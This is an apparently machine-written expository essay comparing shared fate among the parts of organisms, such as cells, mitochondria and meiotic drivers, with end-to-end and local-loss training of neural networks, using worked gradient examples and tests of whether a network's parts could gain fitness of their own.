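# Local learning rules, separate losses and shared fate in neural networks

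## Shared fate in organisms and end-to-end training in neural networks

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing it through a series of layers that each do simple arithmetic. The output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large network has billions of them. Engineers usually train a network end to end. They express the error of its final output as a single number, the loss, and use an algorithm called backpropagation to work out, from the last layer back to the first, which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss. Some researchers instead give layers or groups of layers their own losses, or change each connection using only the information available at that connection.

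An animal's cells can divide and copy their genes, so a cell line or a gene could in principle multiply at the animal's expense. This mostly does not happen, partly because of shared fate, an arrangement in which parts succeed or fail together, so that none can gain at the expense of the whole. End-to-end training looks similar, since it adjusts every parameter according to the same result. Local training seems to remove this shared dependence.

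### Fitness and larger individuals

An entity's fitness is its expected success in persisting and leaving copies that resemble it. *A unified framework for measuring selection on cellular lineages and traits* expresses fitness as a ratio, so if 100 individuals with some trait leave 150 descendants on average, the trait has a fitness of 1.5. Because fitness is an expectation, a plant killed by lightning before it sets seed was no less fit than its genetically identical neighbour. Ecologists still disagree about how to measure fitness in practice, but according to *Different proxies, different stories*, most modern definitions refer to the expected share of an individual's genes in some future population.

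Natural selection requires differences in fitness. If every entity in a population has the same expected number of descendants, one type can become more common than another only by chance. So anything that removes fitness differences among the parts of a body also removes selection among those parts.

This has happened several times in the history of life, and biologists call these events evolutionary transitions in individuality. Free-living bacteria became the mitochondria that supply energy inside larger cells, single cells became animals and plants, and solitary insects became colonies with sterile workers. *Evolutionary Connectionism* repeats the usual criterion, from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, that units able to replicate independently before the transition can replicate only as part of a larger unit after it. Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification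 Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, add that fitness then belongs to the larger unit, and selection no longer acts on the smaller ones individually. They distinguish transitions in which unrelated organisms come together, as the ancestors of mitochondria and their hosts did, from those in which the offspring of one cell stay together, as in animals.

The strength of the connection varies. Stencel (2026), in *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals*, says that entities have a common interest when a rise or fall in the fitness of one implies a change in the same direction for the rest. Stencel distinguishes two kinds of common interest by whether the parts can leave. A cat's nerve cell cannot live alone or move into another cat, so it has a common interest with the rest of the cat "by necessity". In other systems the parts can still leave, so their common interest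 is "by contingency" and lasts only as long as the arrangement does.

### What holds the parts to one fate

In an organism that reproduces without sex, all genes are passed on together, so each gene's success is the same as the organism's. An animal that reproduces sexually carries two versions, or alleles, of most genes, one from each parent. Each egg or sperm receives only one of them, so one allele could gain at the expense of the other. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally makes both alleles equally likely to be passed on. Martí and Larracuente (2023) explain in *Genetic conflict and the origin of multigene families* that, when meiosis is fair, an allele becomes more common only if it benefits the organism that carries it, leaving aside mutation and chance.

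Most familiar animals start as a single fertilised egg, so all their cells are clones. This bottleneck gives the cells a shared fate. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene that makes its bearer give up *c* offspring so that relatives can have *b* more spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, the probability that the relative carries the same gene by descent. Among clones *r* is 1, so a gene that makes a muscle cell give up reproduction can spread as long as the cell's work adds more descendants through the animal's egg or sperm cells than the cell gave up.

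Mutation erodes this agreement during growth, and the next bottleneck restores it. A mutant cell line either leaves no descendants in the next generation or founds a body made entirely of mutants, which competes badly against bodies whose cells work together. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, describe a second safeguard, the early separation of the cells that will produce eggs and sperm (the germline) from the rest. A mutation in a liver cell then cannot reach the next generation, however fast the mutant cells divide. But their main point is that many animals lack one or both safeguards. For decades, laboratories have kept strains of a flatworm that reproduce only by splitting in two, and the worms seem to function as well as their sexual relatives. Slime moulds show why the safeguards still matter. Their cells live separately and gather into a group to form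 spores. In one species, the average relatedness within a group is 0.98, and even that small gap below full relatedness lets some cell lines get more than their share of the spores.

Mitochondria owe their place in the cell to being inherited along with it. A bacterium that passes only from a host to its offspring depends on the host's reproduction as well as its survival. It also meets fewer competing strains. According to Camus, Alexander-Lawrie and colleagues (2022), in *Inheritance through the cytoplasm*, current models suggest that this reduced competition does more to make the association beneficial than the dependence on host reproduction does. Most species inherit mitochondria from only one parent. The leading explanation is that mixing two parents' mitochondria would help variants spread that replicate faster but produce less energy. *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution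 of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria* treats the question as unresolved, since inheritance from one parent also makes it easier for selection to remove harmful mutations.

Biologists disagree about how much conflict there initially was to overcome. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, accepts Boomsma's view that the first multicellular bodies had no conflict among their cells because they were small clones. But Bourke argues that this was possible only because earlier transitions had already brought genes and organelles under control. He adds that insect colonies, which are families rather than clones, did begin with conflicts of interest.

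### Cancer and meiotic drive

Cancer is the familiar case in which shared fate fails. A mutation lets a cell escape the limits on its division, and selection within the body then favours its descendants over normal cells. Traits such as uncontrolled growth and migration to new sites evolve afresh in one cancer after another because, as *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* explains, each gives the cell a fitness advantage over its neighbours. A tumour cell's fitness can therefore rise while the animal's falls, but Howe and colleagues point out that the tumour usually dies with its host, which leaves too little time for selection to build anything complex. The exceptions are a few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams that pass from one animal to another. These outlive their hosts, and some have adaptations that help them avoid the host's defences.

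Meiotic drive lasts longer because it works through the germline. A driver is an allele, or a linked group of them, that gets into more than the expected half of the eggs, sperm or spores. House mice carry one called the t-haplotype. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes how it seems to work in a male with one copy: its genes disrupt a protein that controls swimming in all his sperm, but the sperm that carry the t-haplotype also have a resistant version of the protein that partly restores their movement. Between 90 and 100% of his offspring inherit it. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, depending on the variant, which limits the t-haplotype to between 0 and about 30% of the animals in a population. A driver in maize is passed to 70 to 83% of offspring through the female line, and it also reduces fertility in plants with two copies.

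An allele can spread even though it harms its carriers. Suppose a driver that works in both sexes reaches 90% of its carriers' offspring instead of 50%, an advantage of 1.8 to 1. While the driver is rare, it spreads as long as the harm reduces its carriers' number of offspring by less than 1 − 1/1.8, or about 44%. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, give the general condition as *c* < *t*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the fraction of offspring lost and *t* is the transmission bias, which runs from 0 for fair meiosis to 1 for an allele that reaches every offspring. In this example, *t* is 0.8.

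The other genes in the body suffer the same harm but gain no advantage, so a mutation in one of them that silences the driver can also spread. The "parliament" in Scott and West's title refers to this suppression by other genes, an idea they take from the biologist Leigh. In their models, which cover genes that spread by altering some trait of the body, stronger distorters are suppressed sooner. Fruit flies fit the general pattern of suppression. Most populations worldwide contain the driver Segregation Distorter, but its frequency stays below 10% in each, and *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* attributes this to suppression in one natural population.

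Biologists call such genes selfish, though some dislike the word. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, quote the population geneticist Brian Charlesworth's complaint that genes do not "want" anything. They defend the word as shorthand, provided that formal models back it up. Likewise, a part is called selfish here if it persists or spreads in ways that harm the whole or do not help it, and the word does not imply intent.

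### Training a network of three layers

A network with three layers of one unit each is small enough to work through by hand. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight, its only parameter. Suppose the weights are w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.5 and w₃ = 3, and the network's input is 1. Layer 1 produces 2, layer 2 produces 1, and layer 3 produces the output, 3. The intermediate results are called activations. They change with the input, whereas the weights change only in training. Real networks also apply a nonlinear function after each multiplication. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone, so it would change nothing here.

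Suppose the correct answer was 2. With the loss defined as ½ × (output − target)², this network has a loss of 0.5. The gradient of the loss tells us, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Backpropagation finds it with the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies the rates of change along a path, and it starts from the output:

- The loss changes at a rate of 1 with the output (3 − 2). The output changes at a rate of 1 with w₃, because the activation that enters layer 3 is 1. The gradient for w₃ is 1.
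- The output changes at a rate of 3 with layer 2's activation, because w₃ is 3. That activation changes at a rate of 2 with w₂. The gradient for w₂ is 3 × 2 = 6.
- Layer 2's activation changes at a rate of 0.5 with layer 1's activation, so the loss changes at a rate of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 with that activation. Layer 1's activation changes at a rate of 1 with w₁, and the gradient for w₁ is 1.5.

Each line reuses a number from the line before, so computing all the gradients takes only about as much computation as one forward pass, according to *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026). Training then moves each weight a small step against its gradient. With a step of 0.01 times the gradient, the weights become 1.985, 0.44 and 2.99, the output falls to about 2.61, and the loss drops from 0.5 to about 0.19. Backpropagation here solves a case of the general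 problem called credit assignment, which is working out how much each part contributed to the result of the whole. The gradient for w₁ contains both w₂ and w₃, so layer 1's share of the credit depends on every layer above it.

A stop-gradient between layers 1 and 2 passes activations forward but blocks gradients from flowing back. Layer 2 still receives 2, but the final loss no longer updates w₁. Layer 1 therefore needs a local loss, which trains only that layer (or, in larger networks, a block of consecutive layers). This loss commonly comes from an auxiliary head, a small extra network that turns the layer's activation into a prediction and that engineers discard after training. Suppose the head is a single weight of 0.5. It predicts 0.5 × 2 = 1, the target is still 2, and the local loss is 0.5. The gradient of this loss for w₁ is (1 − 2) × 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, so the same step size raises w₁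 to 2.005, whereas the final loss would have lowered it. If nothing else changes, the local loss falls to 0.4975 and the final loss rises to 0.5075. These numbers were chosen to produce this conflict, and in practice the upper layers would keep learning and could make up the difference. But the example shows that a layer can reduce its local loss while the network's final loss gets worse.

### Why look for alternatives

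Backpropagation has drawbacks that a local method might avoid. The computer has to store activations from the forward pass for use in the backward pass, which *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) identifies as a restriction on mobile and embedded devices. Grigore, Georgescu and Ionescu (2026), in *LocalProp*, cut peak memory by limiting how many blocks a gradient travels through, and found that this span controls a trade-off between memory and accuracy. With backpropagation, a layer also cannot update until the error signal has come back through the layers above it, whereas with a local objective, as *FFR* (2026) explains, it can update as soon as it has its own activations. On suitable hardware, less traffic between layers may also save energy, which is one of the motives in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026).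 Neuroscientists also object that backpropagation sends errors back through the same weights that carried the signal forward, while chemical synapses carry signals one way, as Ororbia, Mali and colleagues (2024) note in *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning*. A method can solve one of these problems without solving the others. Synthetic gradients, which come from small networks that estimate the gradient before it arrives, reduce the waiting, but *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) points out that they still depend on a global error. The alternatives have drawbacks too, and *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (2026) describes noticeable gaps in performance for methods that replace the backward pass with an extra forward one.

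Layer 1 of the small network, behind its stop-gradient, improved on its own measure while the whole network did worse, which resembles what a meiotic driver does to a mouse. But the layer's weight left no copies and displaced no rival, and no layer ever lived independently, as the ancestors of mitochondria did. Whether a part that no longer learns from the common loss gains anything like a fitness of its own will depend largely on what should count as persisting or being copied inside a network.

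## What a single end-to-end loss makes common to all parameters

End-to-end training updates every parameter using the same loss, but each parameter has its own gradient, which is the partial derivative of the loss with respect to that parameter. In the three-layer network above, the gradients were 1, 6 and 1.5, so the same error led to three different steps.

Game theorists would call training on a single end-to-end loss a common-payoff game, in which every player receives the same payoff, so none can do better at another's expense. Each weight is a player, its value is the player's move, and the payoff is the negative of the loss. The word "player", like "selfish", implies no intention.

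Some networks are trained with a literal common payoff. *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, 2022) describes networks in which every unit receives the same broadcast reward. Each unit picks its output partly at random, and the REINFORCE learning rule makes that choice more likely after a high reward. On average, this moves every weight in the direction that increases the reward. But the reward depends on what all the units did together, so it is a very noisy signal for any one of them, and such networks can feasibly solve only simple tasks. A common payoff determines which quantity the parts improve, but it does not solve credit assignment. Backpropagation keeps the common payoff and avoids the noise by calculating a separate partial derivative for each weight.

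### Testing whether a rule descends a single loss

An update rule gives the direction in which each weight will move, for any setting of the weights. One can check whether such a rule descends some single loss, even if nobody has written that loss down. The check relies on the fact that, for a smooth function of two weights *a* and *b*, the slope with respect to *a* changes with *b* at the same rate as the slope with respect to *b* changes with *a*.

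The Jacobian of an update rule is the matrix of these rates, with a row for each weight's update and a column for each weight that might influence it. If the rule descends a single loss, the Jacobian must be symmetric. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) also gives the converse. On an open region without holes, a smooth rule with a symmetric Jacobian is the gradient of some function, which is unique up to an added constant. If the region has a hole, a rule can circulate around it even though its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere outside the hole. If the weights can take any value, their space has no holes.

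Consider a network with two weights, an input of 1, an output of *ab* and a target *t*. The loss is (*ab* − *t*)²/2.

- The update for *a* is −*b*(*ab* − *t*), which changes with *b* at a rate of −(2*ab* − *t*).
- The update for *b* is −*a*(*ab* − *t*), which changes with *a* at a rate of −(2*ab* − *t*).

The two rates are equal, as they should be. With *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *t* = 1, both are −3.

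Suppose we put a stop-gradient after *a* and train *a* on a local loss, (*a* − *s*)²/2, where *s* is its own target. The update for *a* becomes −(*a* − *s*), which doesn't depend on *b*, so its rate of change with *b* is zero. The update for *b* is unchanged, so its rate of change with *a* is still −3. The two rates are equal only where 2*ab* = *t*, so no function of *a* and *b* has these updates as its downhill direction.

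A stop-gradient can keep training from following the gradient of any global objective, even when researchers write down only one loss. An appendix to *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow* (2026) proves this for a model with two parameters and concludes that training is formally a two-player game. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) point out in *The Price of Locality* that forward-forward training, in which each layer has its own objective, does not follow the gradient of any global objective either.

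Separate losses do not always fail the test. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, consider any number of players, each with a loss and some parameters to adjust. If the Jacobian is symmetric, the players are in what game theorists call a potential game, and by descending their own losses they all descend one function. If *a* and *b* had separate losses that did not involve each other, for example, that function would be the sum of the two. In the original definition by Monderer and Shapley, the players' losses may also differ from the common function by positive constants, one for each player. No such constants can rescue the example with the stop-gradient, because multiplying zero by a positive number never gives −3. (The same authors split any Jacobian into shared and opposed parts, which is useful for modules with different losses.)

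The test assumes infinitely small steps, but real training takes larger ones. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, calculate that this makes little difference here. To a first approximation, gradient descent with step size η follows the downhill path of a modified loss, which is the original loss plus η/4 times the squared length of its gradient. The added term favours places where the original loss is less steep, but the modified loss is still one function of all the weights.

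### Common objective and common survival

Parts of a network can share a fate in two senses. They have a common objective if training adjusts all of them to improve the same quantity, and common survival if engineers keep, copy or discard them together. The symmetry test does not test for common survival.

The weights of a finished network normally survive or disappear together. Engineers store them together, and anyone who copies or deletes the network copies or deletes them all. Engineers also often train several versions of a network and keep the one that does best on held-out data. The rejected versions may contain very useful weights, which are discarded with the rest. In this respect weights resemble the genes of an organism that reproduces asexually.

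Neither kind of sharing guarantees the other. In the example at the end of the previous section, layer 1 had its own local loss, but an engineer would still keep or discard it along with the layers above. Layer 1's auxiliary head learned from that same loss, but the engineer would discard it after training.

Pruning breaks common survival even when there is only one loss, because it removes some weights or units and keeps others, usually to make the network smaller or faster. One widely used rule removes the weights closest to zero, even though they may be as important as the weights it keeps. Suppose one network has *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 10, and another has *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1. Both output 1, and removing either weight from either network would reduce the output to zero. But the rule removes *a* from the first network and *b* from the second.

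Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removes this particular problem. With decay of strength λ, the two weights stop moving when *b*(*ab* − *t*) = −λ*a* and *a*(*ab* − *t*) = −λ*b*. Multiplying the first equation by *a* and the second by *b* gives *a*² = *b*², so training ends with two weights of the same size. In larger networks, a weight's size and its importance can differ in many more ways.

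Engineers can instead measure what happens when a part is missing. *Analysing Neural Network Topologies* (2019) treats the neurons of a layer as players in a different kind of game, where a group's payoff is the accuracy the network reaches with only that group active. The full set of neurons does not necessarily have the highest payoff, so a network trained end to end can be more accurate without some of its neurons. Chung describes a measure that needs less computation and dates back to 1961, the size of a unit's outgoing weights. Some methods use scores of this kind to replace units during training.

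Pruning after training does not change the loss the weights were trained on. Because the pruning rule is not part of that loss, gradient descent has no tendency to enlarge a weight to keep it from being pruned. Whether a weight is pruned depends on a property, such as its size, that training changed for other reasons.

### Adam, weight decay and conflicting tasks

Few large networks learn by plain gradient descent. The most popular alternative is probably Adam, which developers used, in its original form or an extended variant, to train language models such as GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. This shrinks the steps of weights with consistently large gradients. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) shows that if Adam used only the latest gradient,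 without averaging, every weight would move by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its own partial derivative. Experiments in *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) suggest that full Adam behaves similarly.

Adam fails the symmetry test even though there is only one loss. At *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *t* = 1, the gradients for *a* and *b* are 2 and 1. If Adam's running averages have settled at these sizes and change so slowly that they are effectively fixed, Adam halves the update for *a* and leaves the update for *b* unchanged, so the two rates in the Jacobian become −1.5 and −3. Multiplying the first by 2 makes them equal again, as Monderer and Shapley's constants allow. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018) describe this geometrically in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*: giving each weight its own learning rate amounts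 to measuring distance differently along each axis, and the rule still descends the same cost.

In practice, Adam's running averages do change, and they depend on past gradients as well as the current weights. Ziyin and colleagues' analysis covers Adam only when its effective update, possibly with these averages included as extra variables, has a symmetric Jacobian. In *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer*, Dereich and Jentzen (2024) prove that Adam follows a direction different from the negative gradient and typically does not settle at points where the gradient of the loss is zero.

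Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Adam symmetry theorem*, study when Adam finds the best answer to a very simple problem. The data take one of two values, and the loss is the squared distance between the parameters and the data, so the best answer is the average of the data. Plain gradient descent on random samples reaches it if the steps shrink suitably. Adam reaches it if and only if the data are symmetrically distributed, which for two different values means that they are equally common. Otherwise a rare, large gradient also enlarges the number that Adam divides by, so it counts for less than it should, and Adam settles too close to the more common value. The error shrinks as Adam averages over more examples at each step. In a sense Adam fails to minimize the common loss here, but a conflict between parameters cannot be the cause, because the theorem holds even when there is only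 one parameter.

Under plain gradient descent, weight decay keeps all the weights on a single loss, even though it pulls each one towards zero regardless of the others. It is equivalent to adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to that loss. The penalty adds −λ*a* to the update for *a* and −λ*b* to the update for *b*. Neither term contains the other weight, so the two rates in the Jacobian stay equal.

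AdamW, which combines Adam with a separate decay step, is harder to classify. According to *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024), it is not clear whether AdamW optimises a specific objective. The paper proves that if AdamW converges when it uses all the data at every step, it reaches a point that satisfies the standard conditions for a minimum of the original loss with every weight constrained to lie between −1/λ and 1/λ.

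Decay can still work against the original loss. In *Cautious Weight Decay*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) apply it only to weights that the optimizer is already moving towards zero. They report that this generally lowered the final loss on held-out data in tests that included language models of 338 million to 2 billion parameters. Ordinary decay therefore seems to do some harm, but the harm comes from a term that engineers add to the common objective, and no weight benefits from it.

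Examples and tasks can also pull in opposite directions. Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, and one example gives it the loss (*w* − 1)²/2 while another gives it (*w* + 1)²/2. Training on the first alone would bring *w* to 1, training on the second alone would bring it to −1, and training on both brings it to 0. In a larger network, the examples could still conflict, but every weight would receive the sum of the two gradients. That sum is the gradient of a single loss, so the Jacobian would remain symmetric.

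Some methods for handling such disagreements give up this property. One of them adds the gradient of an auxiliary task only to the extent that it points the same way as the gradient of the main task. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) gives a counterexample in which the total change along a path between two points depends on the route. The change is 2*a* by one route and 3*a* by the other, where *a* is a constant slope. This is impossible with a single loss, because the difference in a loss between two points is the same by every route.

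### When asymmetry means conflict

A symmetric Jacobian is a poor guide to whether parameters conflict. Adam's rescaling breaks the symmetry without creating conflict, and two players with exactly opposite aims can have a symmetric Jacobian. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, one player adjusts *x* to minimise *x*² + *y*² and the other adjusts *y* to minimise −(*x*² + *y*²). Neither player's step depends on the other's parameter, so the Jacobian is symmetric, and both players descend the function *x*² − *y*². But as *y* grows without limit, so does the first player's loss. Symmetry shows that the players descend some common function, but that function need not be the loss anyone cares about.

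A more direct check is to compare each part's update with the partial derivative of the final loss with respect to that part. A small enough change to a weight lowers the final loss if it has the opposite sign to the derivative and raises the loss if the signs match. The table shows both checks for the two-weight network at *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *t* = 1.

| Training rule | Rate at which *a*'s update changes with *b* | Rate at which *b*'s update changes with *a* | Can a weight's own small step raise the final loss? |
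|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | −3 | −3 | No |
| Adam, with its averages held fixed | −1.5 | −3 | No |
| *a* trained on (*a* − *s*)²/2 | 0 | −3 | Yes, for *a*, depending on *s* |
| *b*'s update reversed | −3 | 3 | Yes, for *b*, whenever it moves |

The answer for Adam leaves out its averaging of past gradients, which can move a weight in a direction that increases the loss for a few steps. This happens because each weight's update lags behind its own gradient, and it doesn't create a conflict between weights.

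Whether a learning rule moves downhill on the loss has to be checked for each part of the network separately. In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) prove that a very wide class of rules that lower a loss can be written as the negative gradient multiplied by a symmetric positive definite matrix. Such a matrix guarantees that the update points partly downhill for the network as a whole. If the matrix mixes the gradients of different weights, one weight can move uphill while the others more than make up for it. If it only rescales each weight's gradient, as separate learning rates do, every weight moves downhill.

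In the third row, lowering *a* would reduce the final loss at the chosen point. A local target of *s* = 0.5 lowers *a*, but a target of *s* = 3 raises it and so conflicts with the final loss there, although the Jacobian is the same in both cases. The damage is temporary, because *b* keeps learning until it reaches *t*/*s* and the final loss is zero. The exception is *s* = 0, where the local loss drives *a* and therefore the output to zero, and changing *b* can't restore the output.

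The fourth row comes from *Curl Descent* (Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic, 2025), which studies networks where some connections follow the gradient in the wrong direction. It calls the neurons with reversed rules adversarial, because their updates in effect push the loss up. In the two-weight network, *a* corrects the output at a speed proportional to *b*², while the reversed *b* increases the error at a speed proportional to *a*². A correct answer is therefore stable only where *b* is larger than *a* in absolute value. If both weights start small, they cycle without settling.

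Larger networks tolerated some reversed weights. In the theoretical analysis, solutions remained stable with up to half of the output layer's weights reversed, depending on the network's shape. Reversing weights in the hidden layer made solutions unstable, and learning chaotic in simulations, unless there were more than about three times as many hidden units as inputs. But in a nonlinear network with 1,010 weights, reversing one weight in the output layer made learning faster. The researchers suggest that by temporarily raising the loss, a reversed weight can move the network away from flat regions where gradient descent slows down. The reversed weights gained no survival advantage, since these networks kept all their weights throughout.

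## What would count as independent fitness for part of a network

Reversed weights and meiotic drivers both work against the whole, but only the drivers spread by doing so. Telling such cases apart requires a standard for when a part has its own fitness, and evolutionary biology supplies most of it.

### Conditions for natural selection

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) sets out three conditions under which a population evolves. The population's members differ (variation), they survive and reproduce at different rates according to those differences (differential fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

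The conditions do not require a particular kind of entity, a particular mechanism of inheritance, or scarce resources. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster still becomes more common. The conditions can even hold for molecules. In experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues, an enzyme copied strands of RNA in a test tube and occasionally made mistakes. When the researchers added a substance that interferes with copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. After 8.2 minutes, the original would have multiplied by 4 and the mutant by about 17. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutation did not affect fitness.

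Clarke (2013), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, builds on these conditions to define a transition as a shift in the level at which heritable variation in fitness occurs. After a complete transition from single cells to animals, for example, heritable differences in fitness occur between whole animals and no longer between the cells within them. Clarke calls a complete transition an idealisation, since almost every real organism keeps some conflict among its parts. If heritable differences in fitness appear among the parts of an organism, the population has begun to move back "downwards". A network whose parts gained independent fitness would be moving in that direction.

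Clarke's definition requires heritable differences in fitness, but selection need not have acted on them yet, so we can assess a training design before anyone has seen a selfish part emerge from it. Clarke also warns that researchers can create an apparent level of selection just by how they group individuals, so something in the world has to do the sorting. In a network, a stop-gradient or a pruning rule can mark out a part in this way, but a researcher choosing a set of weights afterwards cannot.

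### Four questions to ask of a part

These ideas lead to four questions:

1. Does the part have its own measure of success?
2. Can that measure improve while the whole does worse?
3. Does the measure determine whether the part persists, grows or leaves copies?
4. Do the copies resemble the original?

An organism's number of offspring is both the measure of its success and the consequence of it. In a network, a measure of success may have no consequence, because an engineer can calculate a score for a layer and then do nothing with it. Differential fitness therefore raises two questions here, the first and the third.

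Selection among parts can meet Lewontin's conditions without harming the whole, and can even benefit it. Lewontin counts the repair of damaged tissue as selection among cells, in which some cell types divide faster than usual only until the repair is complete. Those cells have a fitness, but it is not independent of the animal's, which is why the list includes the second question.

The part that succeeds may also differ from the part that gets copied. Prieto's *Individuality and Selection Redux* traces this distinction to Dawkins and Hull, who separated the units that pass on variation, such as genes, from the units that interact with the environment, such as bodies. In a network, a block's score comes from its activations, but an engineer would copy its weights. A copy placed at another depth would have the same weights but receive different activations, so its score, and therefore its fitness,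 might be quite different.

A local loss gives part of a network its own measure of success, but it does not determine whether the part can improve by that measure while the whole network gets worse. In the two-weight network above, the local loss on *a* could agree or conflict with the final loss, depending on the local target *s*. Whichever target the engineer chooses, *a* lasts exactly as long as the rest of the network and leaves no copies of its own.

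### Comparing the part and the whole over the same interval

Whether a part can do better while the whole does worse may depend on when the comparison is made. Biologists have argued about a similar question. Michod and Nedelcu wrote in 2003 that the fitness of a group "becomes decoupled" from the fitness of its components during a transition. An experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* seemed to show this. Groups that had evolved under a regime designed to promote a transition persisted better than the ancestral groups but contained fewer cells.

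Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, reject this interpretation, although several of them had worked on the experiment. They prove that the fitness of cells and the fitness of the groups they form are the same when calculated over the same interval, provided that the distribution of group sizes stabilizes. For example, if groups always average 100 cells, the total number of cells is always 100 times the number of groups, so both must grow at the same rate. In the experiment, measuring cells and groups over the same timescale had been impractical. They argue that the result is better described as a trade-off between fast division in the short term and persistence in the long term.

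Conflict within a group is still possible. The proof compares cells with the groups they make up, and a mutant cell line can outgrow its neighbours inside one group. But the proof implies that any comparison of a part with the whole needs a stated interval.

In the two-weight network with *a* = 1, *b* = 2, *t* = 1 and *s* = 3, whether the local and final losses conflict depends on the interval. After one small step, the local loss is lower and the final loss is higher, but by the end of training both are zero. With *s* = 0, the losses still conflict at the end of training. For a training method, the useful intervals are usually one update, a complete training run and, if engineers carry parts over from one network to the next, several runs.

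### Gradient descent as a form of selection

Some writers regard gradient descent itself as a kind of natural selection, in which case every weight might already have a fitness. Elmore, in *Genes did misalignment first*, points to work by Oly Sourbut on when the two coincide. Sourbut's first version assumes the following:

- A fixed function gives every genome a fitness score.
- A genome is a list of continuous numbers, and its length never changes.
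- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are vanishingly small.
- The population consists of one parent and then its two offspring, one of which becomes the next parent.
- Genes never pass between individuals.

One offspring is an exact clone and the other is a mutant, and the fitter one is more likely to become the next parent. The two-weight network shows why this resembles gradient descent. At *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *t* = 1, the gradients of the loss for *a* and *b* are 2 and 1. Suppose a mutation moves one weight up or down by 0.01, and the mutant's chance of replacing its parent is one half plus the amount by which it lowers the loss. That chance is about 52% for a mutant with a lower *a* and 48% for one with a higher *a*. For *b*, the chances are about 51% and 49%. On average, selection lowers *a* twice as fast as *b*, in proportion to the gradients.

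Sourbut also sketches a version with a large population whose genes eventually mix throughout it. Both versions match gradient descent only in the average direction of the steps. Networks usually learn from small random batches of examples, which creates noise with a structure that the mutations lack. If each example pushes two weights in the same direction, up for some examples and down for others, training always moves them together, but the model's mutations move them independently.

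*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) goes further and derives several optimizers from population genetics. It divides a large asexual population into small sub-populations whose genomes drift at random. Grimmer proves that this division represents the population's evolution accurately only if, to a first approximation, the variance of the drift equals the variance of new mutations minus any increase in the sub-population's own variance since the last generation. With this noise added, stochastic gradient descent becomes a valid simulation of evolution, and the sub-population's variance acts as the learning rate. Adam becomes a valid simulation only after a change to its momentum term, which carries past gradients forward.

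None of this gives a single weight a fitness of its own. In Sourbut's first version, the genome is the network's full set of weights, which either becomes the next parent or disappears as a whole. Grimmer's population is asexual, so a genome also passes on more or less intact. Sourbut notes that the models omit the conflict within real genomes, including the distorted inheritance that drivers cause. Even in the version with mixing, all the genes contribute to one fixed fitness function, and none can improve its chances by cheating. Elmore considers recombination, the reshuffling of genes between generations, the biggest difference between meiosis and gradient descent. A weight in ordinary training keeps the same partners throughout, while sexual reproduction gives an allele new ones in each generation.

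Critics also object that a single trained network contains no population. Training repeatedly changes one set of weights and never chooses between rival candidates. Sourbut replies that all the possible small steps can be treated as candidates, which compete on how much each would lower the loss. But the networks that the other steps would have produced never existed, so they had no survival or offspring to compare. The objection seems right for whole networks, except when engineers train several and keep the best.

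A layer may contain thousands of units that differ from one another, much as a body contains many different cells. But ordinary training has no process by which some units leave more copies than others or replace them. Engineers can add one, for example by eliminating some modules and copying others.

### Applying the questions to cells, blocks and weights

The table applies the four questions to six parts. An inactive unit is one whose output is zero for every training example.

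| Part | Own measure of success? | Can it improve while the whole does worse? | Does it determine whether the part persists, grows or leaves copies? | Do copies resemble the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body cell | Yes | Yes, after some mutations | Yes, until the animal dies | Yes |
| Mitochondrion | Yes | Yes, if variants mix | Yes | Yes |
| Transmissible cancer | Yes | Yes | Yes, even after the host dies | Yes |
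| Block behind a stop-gradient | Yes | Depends on the local loss | No | No separate copies |
| Frozen weight | No | No | No | No separate copies |
| Inactive unit | Yes | Yes | Only whether it persists | No separate copies |

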